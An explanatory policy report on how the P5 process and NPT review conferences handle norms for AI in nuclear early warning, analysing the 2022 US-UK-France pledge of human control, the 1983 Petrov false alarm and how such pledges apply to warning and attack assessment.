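# The P5 process and NPT review conferences as venues for norms on AI in nuclear warning

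## What are the P5 process and the NPT review conferences, and where does AI enter nuclear warning?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on nuclear arms. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties, counting North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally disputed. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Diplomats call them the P5 because the same five states hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty.

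The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT discuss nuclear questions in two settings. All NPT parties meet at a Review Conference, normally every five years, and since 2009 the five have also held their own dialogue, the P5 process. Artificial intelligence has come up in both, mostly as a pledge that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of these pledges do not mention the work done in the minutes before that decision. Satellites, radars and computers have to detect a missile launch, a person or machine has to judge whether it is an attack, and staff have to turn the result into advice.

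### The treaty's bargain and its review

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. That promise is in Article VI, which commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and many non-nuclear states hold that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept the promise. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams, 2024) describes a polarisation over disarmament that affects nearly all NPT business.

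No article of the NPT deals with AI or warning systems. The subject comes up under strategic risk reduction, meaning measures short of disarmament that are meant to make nuclear war by miscalculation, accident or escalation less likely. It therefore competes with disarmament for attention. Williams wants NPT parties to take up new technologies, but concedes that their agenda is already full and that the topic could distract from older work.

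A Preparatory Committee meets once in each of the three years before a Review Conference to settle the agenda and debate the issues. The conference then lasts four weeks. *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the procedure. After a general debate, delegates divide into three Main Committees, on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The committee chairs draft reports, and the conference president, who has always come from a non-nuclear state, combines them into one final document. Main Committee I covers Article VI and most of the discussion of nuclear risk.

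States agreed on nothing of substance at the preparatory sessions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats. In 2023, Russia and Iran kept the chair's factual summary of the debate out of the official documents.

The rules of procedure allow a vote on matters of substance, but only after delegates have exhausted every effort at consensus. Under Rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the president must first defer the vote for 48 hours and try again for agreement. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the states taking part. Under these rules, the non-nuclear states could outvote all five nuclear-weapon states, but no conference has adopted a final document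 that way. A text about nuclear forces that passed against the votes of the states that own them would do little to constrain those forces.

In practice each state has a veto, so review conferences often end without an agreed outcome. According to MP-IDSA's table of results, parties agreed on an outcome in 1975, 1985, 1995, 2000 and 2010, and failed to do so in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015 and 2022. The 1995 outcome was a set of decisions that included the treaty's indefinite extension. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the next will meet in 2031.

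States also adopt or reject a final document as a whole, so a dispute about something else can block a paragraph on technology. This happened in 2022, when Russia blocked consensus over language connected with the war in Ukraine. Williams counted 27 uses of the word "technology" in that year's draft, only one of which concerned the effect of new technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. That passage would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" that disruptive technologies and cyber capacities create for nuclear weapons, and to refrain from related actions that could raise nuclear risks.

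### The P5 process

An agreement in the P5 process needs the consent of only five governments. The United Kingdom started the process so that the nuclear-weapon states could build confidence among themselves and show the other parties that they took Article VI seriously. It has no basis in the treaty and no secretariat. The five take turns as chair, and the chair has much influence over what they discuss. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that the talks under China and then the United Kingdom centred on nuclear doctrines, meaning each state's account of when and why it might use nuclear weapons. France was due to take over as chair in the summer of 2026.

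The P5 last issued a joint statement in 2022. The P5 process avoids disputes involving the other 186 NPT parties, but those among the United States, Russia and China remain, and any of the five states can still block a joint text.

### What the different texts are worth

Papers from these forums differ in whose agreement they require. A working paper requires only its sponsors' agreement. Any party or group of parties can submit one, and the conference secretariat circulates it, but everyone else is free to ignore it. The pledge of human control that the United States, the United Kingdom and France made in 2022 has the status of a working paper. A national report is one state's account to the other parties of how it carries out the treaty. It commits nobody else, although other governments can quote it back to the state that wrote it.

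A joint statement commits the states that join it. At the 2025 preparatory session, for instance, the Philippines, with the support of 35 states, delivered one on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. On how nuclear command works, a statement by all five nuclear-weapon states would count for more than one by a hundred other states.

A final document has the consent of every party at the conference, and later conferences continue to refer to it. The 2000 document contained 13 practical steps towards disarmament and the 2010 document a 64-point action plan, and the Preparatory Committee still listed both among the texts that delegates in 2026 should take into account. But a final document is a political agreement, not an amendment to the treaty, and Williams reports that states disagree over whether such past commitments are legally binding. MP-IDSA links the failure of the 2005 conference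 partly to Washington's retreat from disarmament commitments it had accepted earlier. A draft that the conference never adopts commits no one, no matter how many delegations would have accepted it.

### From sensor to order

US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, divides its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into three functions, "Detect, Decide, Direct". General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, explained them to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. The table breaks the sequence into more steps and lists the American terms alongside them.

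| Step | What happens | Function | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites see the exhaust of a rising missile; radars pick it up later | Early warning | Detect |
| Classification | Software and crews judge whether the signal is a missile, of what type, and whether it is part of an attack | Early warning | Detect |
| Assessment | Commanders tell leaders how large the attack is, where it is heading and how sure they are | Decision support | Detect |
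| Options | Staff and advisers set out possible responses | Decision support | Decide |
| Decision | The head of state or government chooses | Neither; this is the step that most pledges cover | Decide |
| Transmission | Communications systems carry the order to the forces | Neither | Direct |

Early warning and decision support overlap. Cotton put attack assessment under "Detect", but an estimate of an attack's size and targets already influences the advice a leader receives.

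Several American commands share the work of nuclear warning. Space Command runs the satellites and radars, the Missile Warning Center, and the system that combines their data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system, as senators noted in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, their questions to Cotton's successor. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, delivers the warning and the attack assessment to both governments.

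An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. Satellites can detect a launch within a minute or so, but radars can't detect the missile until it climbs over their horizon. Crews then need time to assess the signals, and officials need time to join a conference call. After the president decides, the forces need several minutes to receive and carry out the order. This leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental attack, though Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six.

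These minutes matter most to a government that wants to be able to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. The United States and Russia keep that ability. A state whose weapons are on submarines at sea, as Britain's are, can wait for more information before deciding whether to fire.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. The computer rated it as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile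 exhaust. Petrov made his judgement at the classification step, before anyone had asked the Soviet leadership for a decision. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists Serpukhov-15 as one of two centres that still receive data from Russia's early-warning satellites, and estimates that four satellites of the current generation may have been working in January 2026.

### What officials have said about AI at these steps

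Computers have sorted warning data since the Cold War, mostly by rules that engineers wrote. The newer question is about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. American officials have discussed it more freely than British or Russian ones, though they have mainly described intentions. Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting it in nuclear systems, which suggests that adoption had not gone far by early 2025. In that part of his testimony he was writing largely about cybersecurity, where he wanted AI and data analytics to help staff see what is happening on the networks and respond faster.

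Space Systems Command, a lower-level body that buys equipment for the US Space Force, refers more specifically to classification in its article *The Guardian's Edge*. The article describes plans for AI tools built around a single mission, such as a possible application that would help a missile-warning crew "instantly determine what type of missile they are tracking". This example illustrates what such a tool could do, and the article does not announce that one is in service.

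New missiles give militaries a reason to want AI in nuclear warning. Guillot (2026), in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*, told senators as NORAD's commander that China is developing missiles whose flight paths make it harder to give usable warning. Some carry gliders that manoeuvre at hypersonic speed. Others would send a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit, and Guillot expects Russia to use that method to approach from the south and evade older American radars. In his answer to the Senate, Correll proposed adding unconventional sensors to the warning network so that commanders have fuller information when they advise national leaders. He did not mention AI at that point, but more sensors mean more data to combine in the same few minutes.

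As head of Strategic Command, Correll has been more direct about AI in general. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as expecting a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to harness it responsibly in sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control, and he also called for integration that preserves human judgment. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reported that Correll told a conference in Omaha in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control while also integrating AI and autonomous systems. Salem gives no detail of where the two programmes overlap.

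British ministers have limited their answers to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what work was under way on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Coaker (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, replied for the government that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of the weapons and that ministers do not discuss the details of command and control. A year later a member of parliament asked about safeguards for AI in the submarine deterrent. Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, promised "human political control" at all times, "regardless of any potential application" of AI in strategic systems. The answer does not rule out such applications or specify where they might be.

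Russia has included a comparable statement in a national report to the other NPT parties. *Messages from Moscow*, a Strategic Simplicity newsletter, quotes the report's promise of "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", which appears beside a reminder that the president decides whether to use them. The newsletter's writer had not seen such a statement from Russia before, and notes that China made one jointly with the United States in 2024. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has therefore now endorsed human control in at least one document.

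### How a pledge about the decision can miss the warning

A government can fully keep such a pledge and still let software classify warning signals. Suppose that a trained model labels a set of infrared signals as incoming missiles, another program ranks the possible responses, and the president picks one. A person has made the decision, but machines produced both the assessment and the options, and the president had only a few minutes and no separate way to check either. If software had done Petrov's job in 1983 and passed the alarm up, the Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but they would have started from a report of an attack. Nobody can know what they would have done, since other officers and the ground radars were also checks between the alarm and a launch.

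A witness to a committee of the UK Parliament argued that human control over the use of nuclear weapons is not enough, because decision-makers also need accurate information and as much time as possible to consider it. The witness added that an attacker could use AI to hack or deceive early-warning systems, and a state's promise about its own chain of command does not reduce that danger.

Cotton's commitment covers earlier stages of a nuclear decision than the British one. He promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, and "informing" can reasonably be read to include warning and assessment. It is less clear what the human must do at those stages. An operator who has ten seconds to confirm a model's label is in the loop, and so is a crew that examines the raw signal and can overrule the machine, but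 the two arrangements offer very different protection against a false alarm like the one in 1983.

AI might also make warning safer. Williams and Jessica Cox have suggested that it could improve leaders' understanding of events in a crisis. A model trained to recognize sunlight on clouds might have prevented Petrov's false alarm, and faster processing could give a president more minutes to decide. But no one has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train and test such a model on simulations and test launches. The unusual conditions that cause false alarms are the ones most likely to be missing from those data. Operators under time pressure also tend to trust a system that reports high confidence. A complete ban on AI in early warning would give up the possible gains, and Washington would probably refuse it, judging by the American plans. A useful commitment would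 have to specify what people check before a warning reaches the leader, and what independent evidence they check it against.

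## What did the United States, United Kingdom and France promise in 2022, and does it cover warning?

The nearest thing to such a commitment is one sentence in a three-page working paper from the summer of 2022, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. In it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed nine measures for reducing nuclear risk. The seventh, in paragraph 5(vii), was to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. Read in its ordinary sense, "informing" includes early warning and decision support, so this promise covers more than most such promises. It is much less clear what people have to do at those stages. Each government judges for itself which actions are critical and how involved a person must be.

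The paper does not mention AI, so paragraph 5(vii) applies equally to a trained model and to the older rule-based software that raised the alarm in 1983. This is useful because no government can escape the promise by arguing that its software is not AI. But the paragraph also sets no requirements specific to machine learning, such as testing a model on conditions missing from its training data.

### Paragraph 5(vii), phrase by phrase

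The sentence opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy" and uses the verb "maintain", so the three governments were describing something they said they already did. None of them had to change a system or procedure to comply, and they included no arrangement for reporting or checking compliance.

A person controls an outcome if he or she can change it, while an operator who only reads out an alert is involved without having control. The commitment joins the two words with "and", so both should be present. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, separates a human "in the loop", whose authorisation a system needs before it acts, from one "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but need not approve it. A supervisor on the loop has a kind of control without taking part, so a government that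 promised both control and involvement would seem to have to provide more than that.

This is an inference from two undefined words, though. The Pentagon wrote its definition of "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that select and engage targets, so it fits awkwardly with a crew reading radar data. The definition may also change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Internationally, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

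The word "critical" limits the promise most. The three governments promised human control for "all actions" that are critical, but they neither listed those actions nor gave a test for identifying them. In a country that might launch on warning, misclassifying a radar track could contribute to a nuclear strike within minutes, so classification seems clearly critical. An official might still argue that no single classification is critical, because American crews look for confirmation from a second type of sensor before they treat a warning as genuine. The more checks a warning system has, the easier it becomes to call any one of them non-critical. A government could use that argument to automate the checks one at a time without ever admitting a breach. Britain could argue instead that early warning matters less to its decision than to an American one, because its submarines can wait out an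 attack.

The word "actions" is a poor fit for another kind of error, the missed launch. Warning software mostly discards signals that don't matter. If it wrongly discards signals from a real launch, which engineers call a false negative, the crew sees nothing and nobody takes any action. The promise is easier to apply to a false alarm, or false positive, because somebody at least has to pass the alarm on. SIPRI lists both errors among the risks of relying more on AI in nuclear systems.

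The case for including early warning rests on the word "informing". Since executing a decision comes after it is made, informing must refer to what happens before, when a leader learns of an attack and hears the options. American doctrine supports this reading. A brief from the Washington think tank CSIS lists the five functions of NC3 from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. The first is "detection, warning, and attack characterization", followed by nuclear planning and conferences among decision-makers. All three help a president choose. A satellite warning that sets off an emergency conference call would naturally count as informing the decision made on that call.

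The promise ends with the words "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Sovereign" appears to keep each decision within the state that makes it, which suits three allies with separate chains of command. "Employment" means use. A warning can also lead commanders to put bombers in the air or send submarines to sea, and an adversary might see either as preparation for an attack. Those are not clearly decisions about use, so a machine-generated false alarm could make a crisis worse in ways the promise does not cover.

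### The promise about time

In paragraph 5(v), the three governments wrote that they continue to institute policies and procedures for "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis. They did not specify how much time would be sufficient.

The two paragraphs cover who must take part and how much time the leader should have, but not the quality of the evidence. A president could have people involved at every stage and several minutes to think, yet still be relying on a report based on one sensor and one model. In paragraph 5(viii), the three states offer to work on secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. This might help a little, because a leader could then call the supposed attacker.

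The promises about people and time can also conflict. The time a crew spends checking a warning reduces the roughly ten minutes the president has to decide. An official could therefore cite 5(v) to justify automating classification, since faster software would give the leader longer to think. This is a serious argument, but extra minutes help little if the leader cannot tell whether the alarm is real. The conflict mostly disappears if a government is willing to absorb an attack before responding. The paper does not mention launch on warning, though no practice does more to determine how much time a leader has.

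### Where the wording came from

In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm a policy that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This policy covered only the decision to use them. Britain's first promise was similar. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however it used AI in its strategic systems. Ministers exercise political control, and the promise does not specify what software may do before information reaches them.

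The joint working paper, dated 29 July 2022, also covered the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons and those that carry it out. That October, the Biden administration made nearly the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, with two changes. It replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and it referred to decisions by the President "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment", which covers ending a nuclear exchange as well as starting one. General Cotton followed this version in his testimony of March 2025.

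The United States then tried to get other governments to adopt the sentence. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the nuclear clause in almost exactly the working paper's words. The department dropped the clause when it reissued the declaration in November 2023 with several dozen endorsing states. This did not withdraw the three governments' separate pledge of 2022, but states joining the main American initiative on military AI were no longer endorsing anything about nuclear weapons.

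The wording reappeared in September 2024 in the non-binding Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. They included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China did not adopt it, according to the AFP report *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), in Fortune. The Blueprint keeps the phrase about "informing and executing" but replaces the three governments' "we will maintain" with "especially crucial to maintain", so it no longer identifies who has to maintain human control. Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention the informing stage.

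### Have the three governments kept to it?

None of the three has dropped the pledge. They restated it together on 31 October 2025 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, when they voted against L.56, a Mexican resolution about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, then repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word as a "long-standing commitment".

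So the three governments do not see their promise as a reason to keep AI out of NC3. Four days before that statement, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) had argued that AI would reduce unintended harm in war by improving commanders' "situational awareness". The American delegate was not talking about nuclear forces in particular, but early warning supplies that kind of awareness, and Washington evidently thinks AI does this well.

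American statements since then have varied in how much they cover. In February 2026 a senior defence official told *The Washington Post* that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". Kris Yotam's wiki quotes the statement in *Nuclear command and control*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The statement does not mention informing those decisions. The official was denying any plan to let AI make the decision, so the shorter wording may reflect the subject of the conversation rather than a change of policy.

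Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported that a month later Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that the department did not plan a new posture review, and praised the 2018 declaratory policy. This left the standing of the "human in the loop" sentence unclear, because it comes from the 2022 review. The administration largely settled the matter in the American national report to the 2026 Review Conference, where it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

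That version drops the words "all actions critical to". The promise might now be broader, because an official can no longer exclude a step by calling it non-critical. It might also be weaker, because the older wording called for a human in every critical action, whereas one person somewhere between the sensor and the president might satisfy the new one. The drafters may only have been shortening a long sentence, but whether a warning centre complies when software does most of the work and one officer signs off at the end would depend on which version is applied.

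Congress has adopted a narrower policy. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section contains no matching principle for informing those decisions, and its opening part supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early-warning capabilities while people keep the final authorisation. That goes a little beyond the text, since protecting a network from intruders is different from interpreting its sensor data, but nothing in the section forbids using AI to interpret the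 data.

Later defence bills have not filled the gap. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of nuclear provisions in the act for 2026, covers missiles, bombers and new warheads and does not mention AI. For 2027 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a flat ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, and that the House committee's version was less specific. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still cited the two committees' bills. If the Senate committee's ban became law, it would be stricter than the working paper on the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would not cover warning.

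British ministers have joined their allies in endorsing the pledge's wording on "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, most recently in the joint statement of October 2025. But when they answered a member of parliament in 2026, they went back to "human political control", the phrase used in June 2022. The two are compatible, but only the pledge's wording gives a member of parliament grounds to ask about warning. According to the Arms Control Association, France's national report for 2026 recalls the pledge under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France has thus confirmed the pledge without explaining how it applies to warning.

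### An officer with ninety seconds

Suppose a radar picks up an object and software labels it as part of a missile attack. A duty officer has ninety seconds to confirm the label and does so. An emergency conference begins, and a few minutes later the president chooses a response. Whether this keeps the 2022 promise depends on the promise's wording and on how the designers set up the officer's job. The table compares three ways to set up that job.

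| Reading | Officer sees only the label, and can reject it | Officer sees the radar data and a second sensor | Warning goes ahead unless the officer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human makes the decision (British formula of June 2022; Pentagon statement of February 2026) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Humans act in carrying it out (section 1638) | Satisfied, if people execute the order | Satisfied, if people execute the order | Satisfied, if people execute the order |
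| Working paper, read loosely | Satisfied | Satisfied | Arguable |
| Working paper, read strictly | Breached | Satisfied, if ninety seconds is enough | Breached |

The first two readings would be satisfied even if there were no officer. The officer's job matters only under the working paper, where the result depends on what "control" means. On the loose reading, a person need only have taken part in a critical step and had the power to say no. On the strict reading, the officer must also be able to reach a different answer from the software's on some basis other than its output. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score can do little more than guess how often the software is wrong.

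That may be slightly unfair to officers. Petrov rejected his computer's alarm largely on general knowledge, and an officer who sees only a label might do the same. But it would be reckless to design a warning system that relies on every duty officer being as sceptical as Petrov, and ninety seconds is little time to become confident enough to overrule a machine.

The strict reading is better, because under the loose reading "control" adds almost nothing to "involvement". But no outside body can impose the strict reading. The three governments could run any of these arrangements and call it human control, and they would not have to describe it to anyone.

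What happens when the ninety seconds run out is as important as what the officer sees. If silence counts as consent, the officer is only on the loop, and being distracted or confused has the same effect as agreeing. If the warning stops until somebody confirms it, the officer is in the loop, but the president could lose minutes in a real attack. Designers could also send the warning on marked as unconfirmed, so that the president keeps those minutes and knows how weak the evidence is. The working paper does not favour any of these designs.

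The promise of sufficient time in paragraph 5(v) applies to "leaders", so giving a duty officer ninety seconds does not breach it directly. There might be a breach if the whole process left the president too little time, and in this case the officer's check has already used 15 per cent of a ten-minute allowance. One could argue that a "deliberate process" must be deliberate at every stage, including the officer's, but the drafters did not specify this.

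The software could also make the opposite error, labelling a real missile as debris and showing the officer nothing. If the president never hears of the missile, no decision takes place, so the formulas that cover only decisions do not apply. Under the strict reading of the working paper, this is still a breach, because a machine alone determined what the president would know. To comply, a government would have to let crews sample the discarded signals or set the software to pass on doubtful ones, and crews would then face more false alarms.

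### A paper by three allies, with Russia in its first paragraph

Critics can object that the working paper was partly aimed at Russia. The three governments condemn Russia's war in Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions" in the first paragraph, and call on Moscow to end its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". Their ministers repeated the demand on 1 August 2022 in the *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), which also presented the paper to the conference. A Russian diplomat who endorsed the paper's list of responsible practices would have accepted the standard its sponsors had just used to judge Russia irresponsible.

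The word "responsible" is itself a source of dispute in NPT meetings. Megan Dee, a political scientist at the University of Stirling, collected 330 uses of it and related words from the 2025 Preparatory Committee. *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT* (Dee 2025) shows that the nuclear-weapon states often used such words to blame one another. Britain called Russia an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state", the United States told China to demonstrate responsibility by being more open, and China accused the United States of evading its responsibility for disarmament. Dee recommends that states discuss what their responsibilities are instead of arguing about who is responsible. By that standard, paragraph 5(vii) is a better start than the title of the document that contains it.

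The sponsors are also all NATO members. Reaching Critical Will lists a joint paper on strategic risk reduction that all five nuclear-weapon states submitted to the same conference, but they submitted it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By July 2022 a second paper with Russia was probably no longer possible. Relations have not recovered much since. In CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues 2025 Consensus Statement* (2026), former officials and experts from the three Western nuclear-weapon states see little interest in Russia or China in working with those three states on non-proliferation. They also want a more ambitious agenda for the P5 process, but they do not suggest AI as an item.

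France, the United Kingdom and the United States can fairly reply that in paragraph 5 they offered to help find risk-reduction measures that the whole conference could accept, and that they put human control on the list that follows. The sentence on human control does not mention Russia, Ukraine or NATO, so a drafter can use it without the paper's accusations. The states in Seoul did so in 2024, and Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside both the NPT and NATO, accepted the result.

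This answers the objection about authorship, but any state that adopts the sentence also adopts the words "critical" and "involvement". Under that wording, Russia, China and the three governments that wrote it could all keep a warning centre in which the officer sees only a label.

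## What can the five nuclear-weapon states agree among themselves in the P5 process?

The five governments could use the P5 process to tell one another how they interpret words like "critical" and "involvement", which would give those words more meaning. Their officials meet privately, compare nuclear doctrines, and have twice agreed on definitions of nuclear terms. They have also issued joint statements of principle. But none of their published texts contains a new rule on how any of the five operates its nuclear forces, and they have not agreed on a joint statement since January 2022.

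### From a laboratory meeting to a standing dialogue

In February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host a technical conference at which the five states' nuclear laboratories would discuss how to verify disarmament. After the failed Review Conference of 2005, the five states wanted to avoid a second failure in 2010. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), which draws on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, reports that the agenda had widened by the first conference, in London in September 2009, and that most of the participants were policy officials.

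The five held a formal conference every year from 2011 to 2016, then none for two years as relations among them worsened. They met again in Beijing in 2019, London in 2020 and Paris in December 2021. Between conferences, senior officials known as principals reviewed progress alongside other meetings, and small groups of experts worked on single topics. Officials told Hoell and Persbo that they did not want fixed procedures, because they needed to adjust quickly to events. A chair who wanted to add AI to the agenda would therefore have to persuade the other four governments rather than amend a mandate.

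Some of the early work was practical. In 2012 American officials showed their counterparts around the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which exchanges notifications with other governments, including some of missile launches, under several agreements. In 2014 the five visited the Chinese data centre that supports the nuclear test-ban treaty. The Washington visit is about as close to early warning as the published record comes, since a state that knows about a test launch in advance is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

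### The glossary

The five states agreed in 2009 to work on common definitions, and in 2011 they set up a working group led by China. They published the first edition of the *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* for the 2015 Review Conference. Experts met three times in Beijing in 2019 and again in London in February 2020 to prepare a second edition, which still needed approval from the five capitals. The five endorsed it in Paris in December 2021 and decided to submit it to the next Review Conference as a joint working paper.

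Many non-nuclear states were unimpressed. The first edition took some of its definitions from existing glossaries, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and left out much of the vocabulary of disarmament. One critic told Hoell and Persbo that the project added insult to injury while the five were questioning older disarmament commitments. An official from one of the five replied that American and Soviet negotiators had learned the value of shared terms the hard way, and that a state which adopts an existing definition reaffirms the earlier work. That is fair, but it also means that the five agreed most easily on terms that others had already defined.

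The glossary records what terms mean when the five states use them together, and it does not require any state to change a weapon, a procedure or a plan. Definitions matter more than usual for AI in nuclear warning, though. The 2022 working paper by the three Western nuclear-weapon states depends on words it never defines. An agreed entry for "human control" could specify whether an officer who sees only a software label has such control. Entries for "early warning", "attack assessment" and "decision support" would help establish which stages a promise covers.

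"Early warning" would probably be the easiest of these terms to define, because military establishments have used it for decades. "Human control" would be much harder, since governments have no accepted definition to borrow. The first edition of the P5 glossary took six years, and the second took five, counting from the 2016 decision to continue the work. If the five states began on warning terms now and worked at the same pace, they would finish around the 2031 Review Conference.

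### Exchanges on doctrine

Doctrine has been the most durable item on the agenda. Hoell and Persbo describe an exchange in New York in October 2019, when Britain was chair. The five states shared their doctrines before the meeting, made short national statements and then asked one another questions. They planned a second session in Geneva for November, moved it to January 2020 because one state's experts were unavailable, and had still not held it by July. At their London conference in February 2020, they nonetheless made the discussion a permanent part of the process.

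Officials from all five states told Hoell and Persbo that the exchanges were of immense value, but declined to give an example of a misunderstanding that the talks had cleared up. Hoell and Persbo suggest that the officials wanted to avoid embarrassing one another. That may well be right, but outsiders have only the participants' word that the exchanges work.

The Paris communiqué of December 2021, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, describes the five states' discussions of nuclear doctrine as a "tangible risk reduction measure" in their own right. The discussions do not limit what doctrine a state may adopt, and Russia lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons in 2024 while they were continuing.

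### The leaders' statement of January 2022

The best-known product of the P5 process came out of that Paris meeting. On 3 January 2022 the five leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Officials negotiated the statement without a meeting of the leaders. In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, recalls that each of the five insisted on extra text that diluted the original. The statement adds, for example, that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" for as long as they exist, which lets each government endorse the 1985 sentence and keep its deterrent.

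The five also repeated earlier assurances that they do not target one another. In the passage most relevant to warning, they say that they each intend to maintain and strengthen "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". That wording covers a launch by a rogue crew, which would be unauthorised, and an accidental launch, which would be unintended. A launch that a president orders because of a false alarm is harder to classify, because the president authorises it and means to do it, but only in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way. One could reasonably call that unintended use, in which case the leaders have already accepted a general duty to guard against bad warning. However, they stated only an intention and left each state to choose its own measures.

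Non-nuclear states welcomed the statement and asked for more. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that press for disarmament, wanted the five to act on it, and warned that risk reduction without disarmament encourages the illusion that the world can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely. A P5 statement on AI would probably draw the same complaint.

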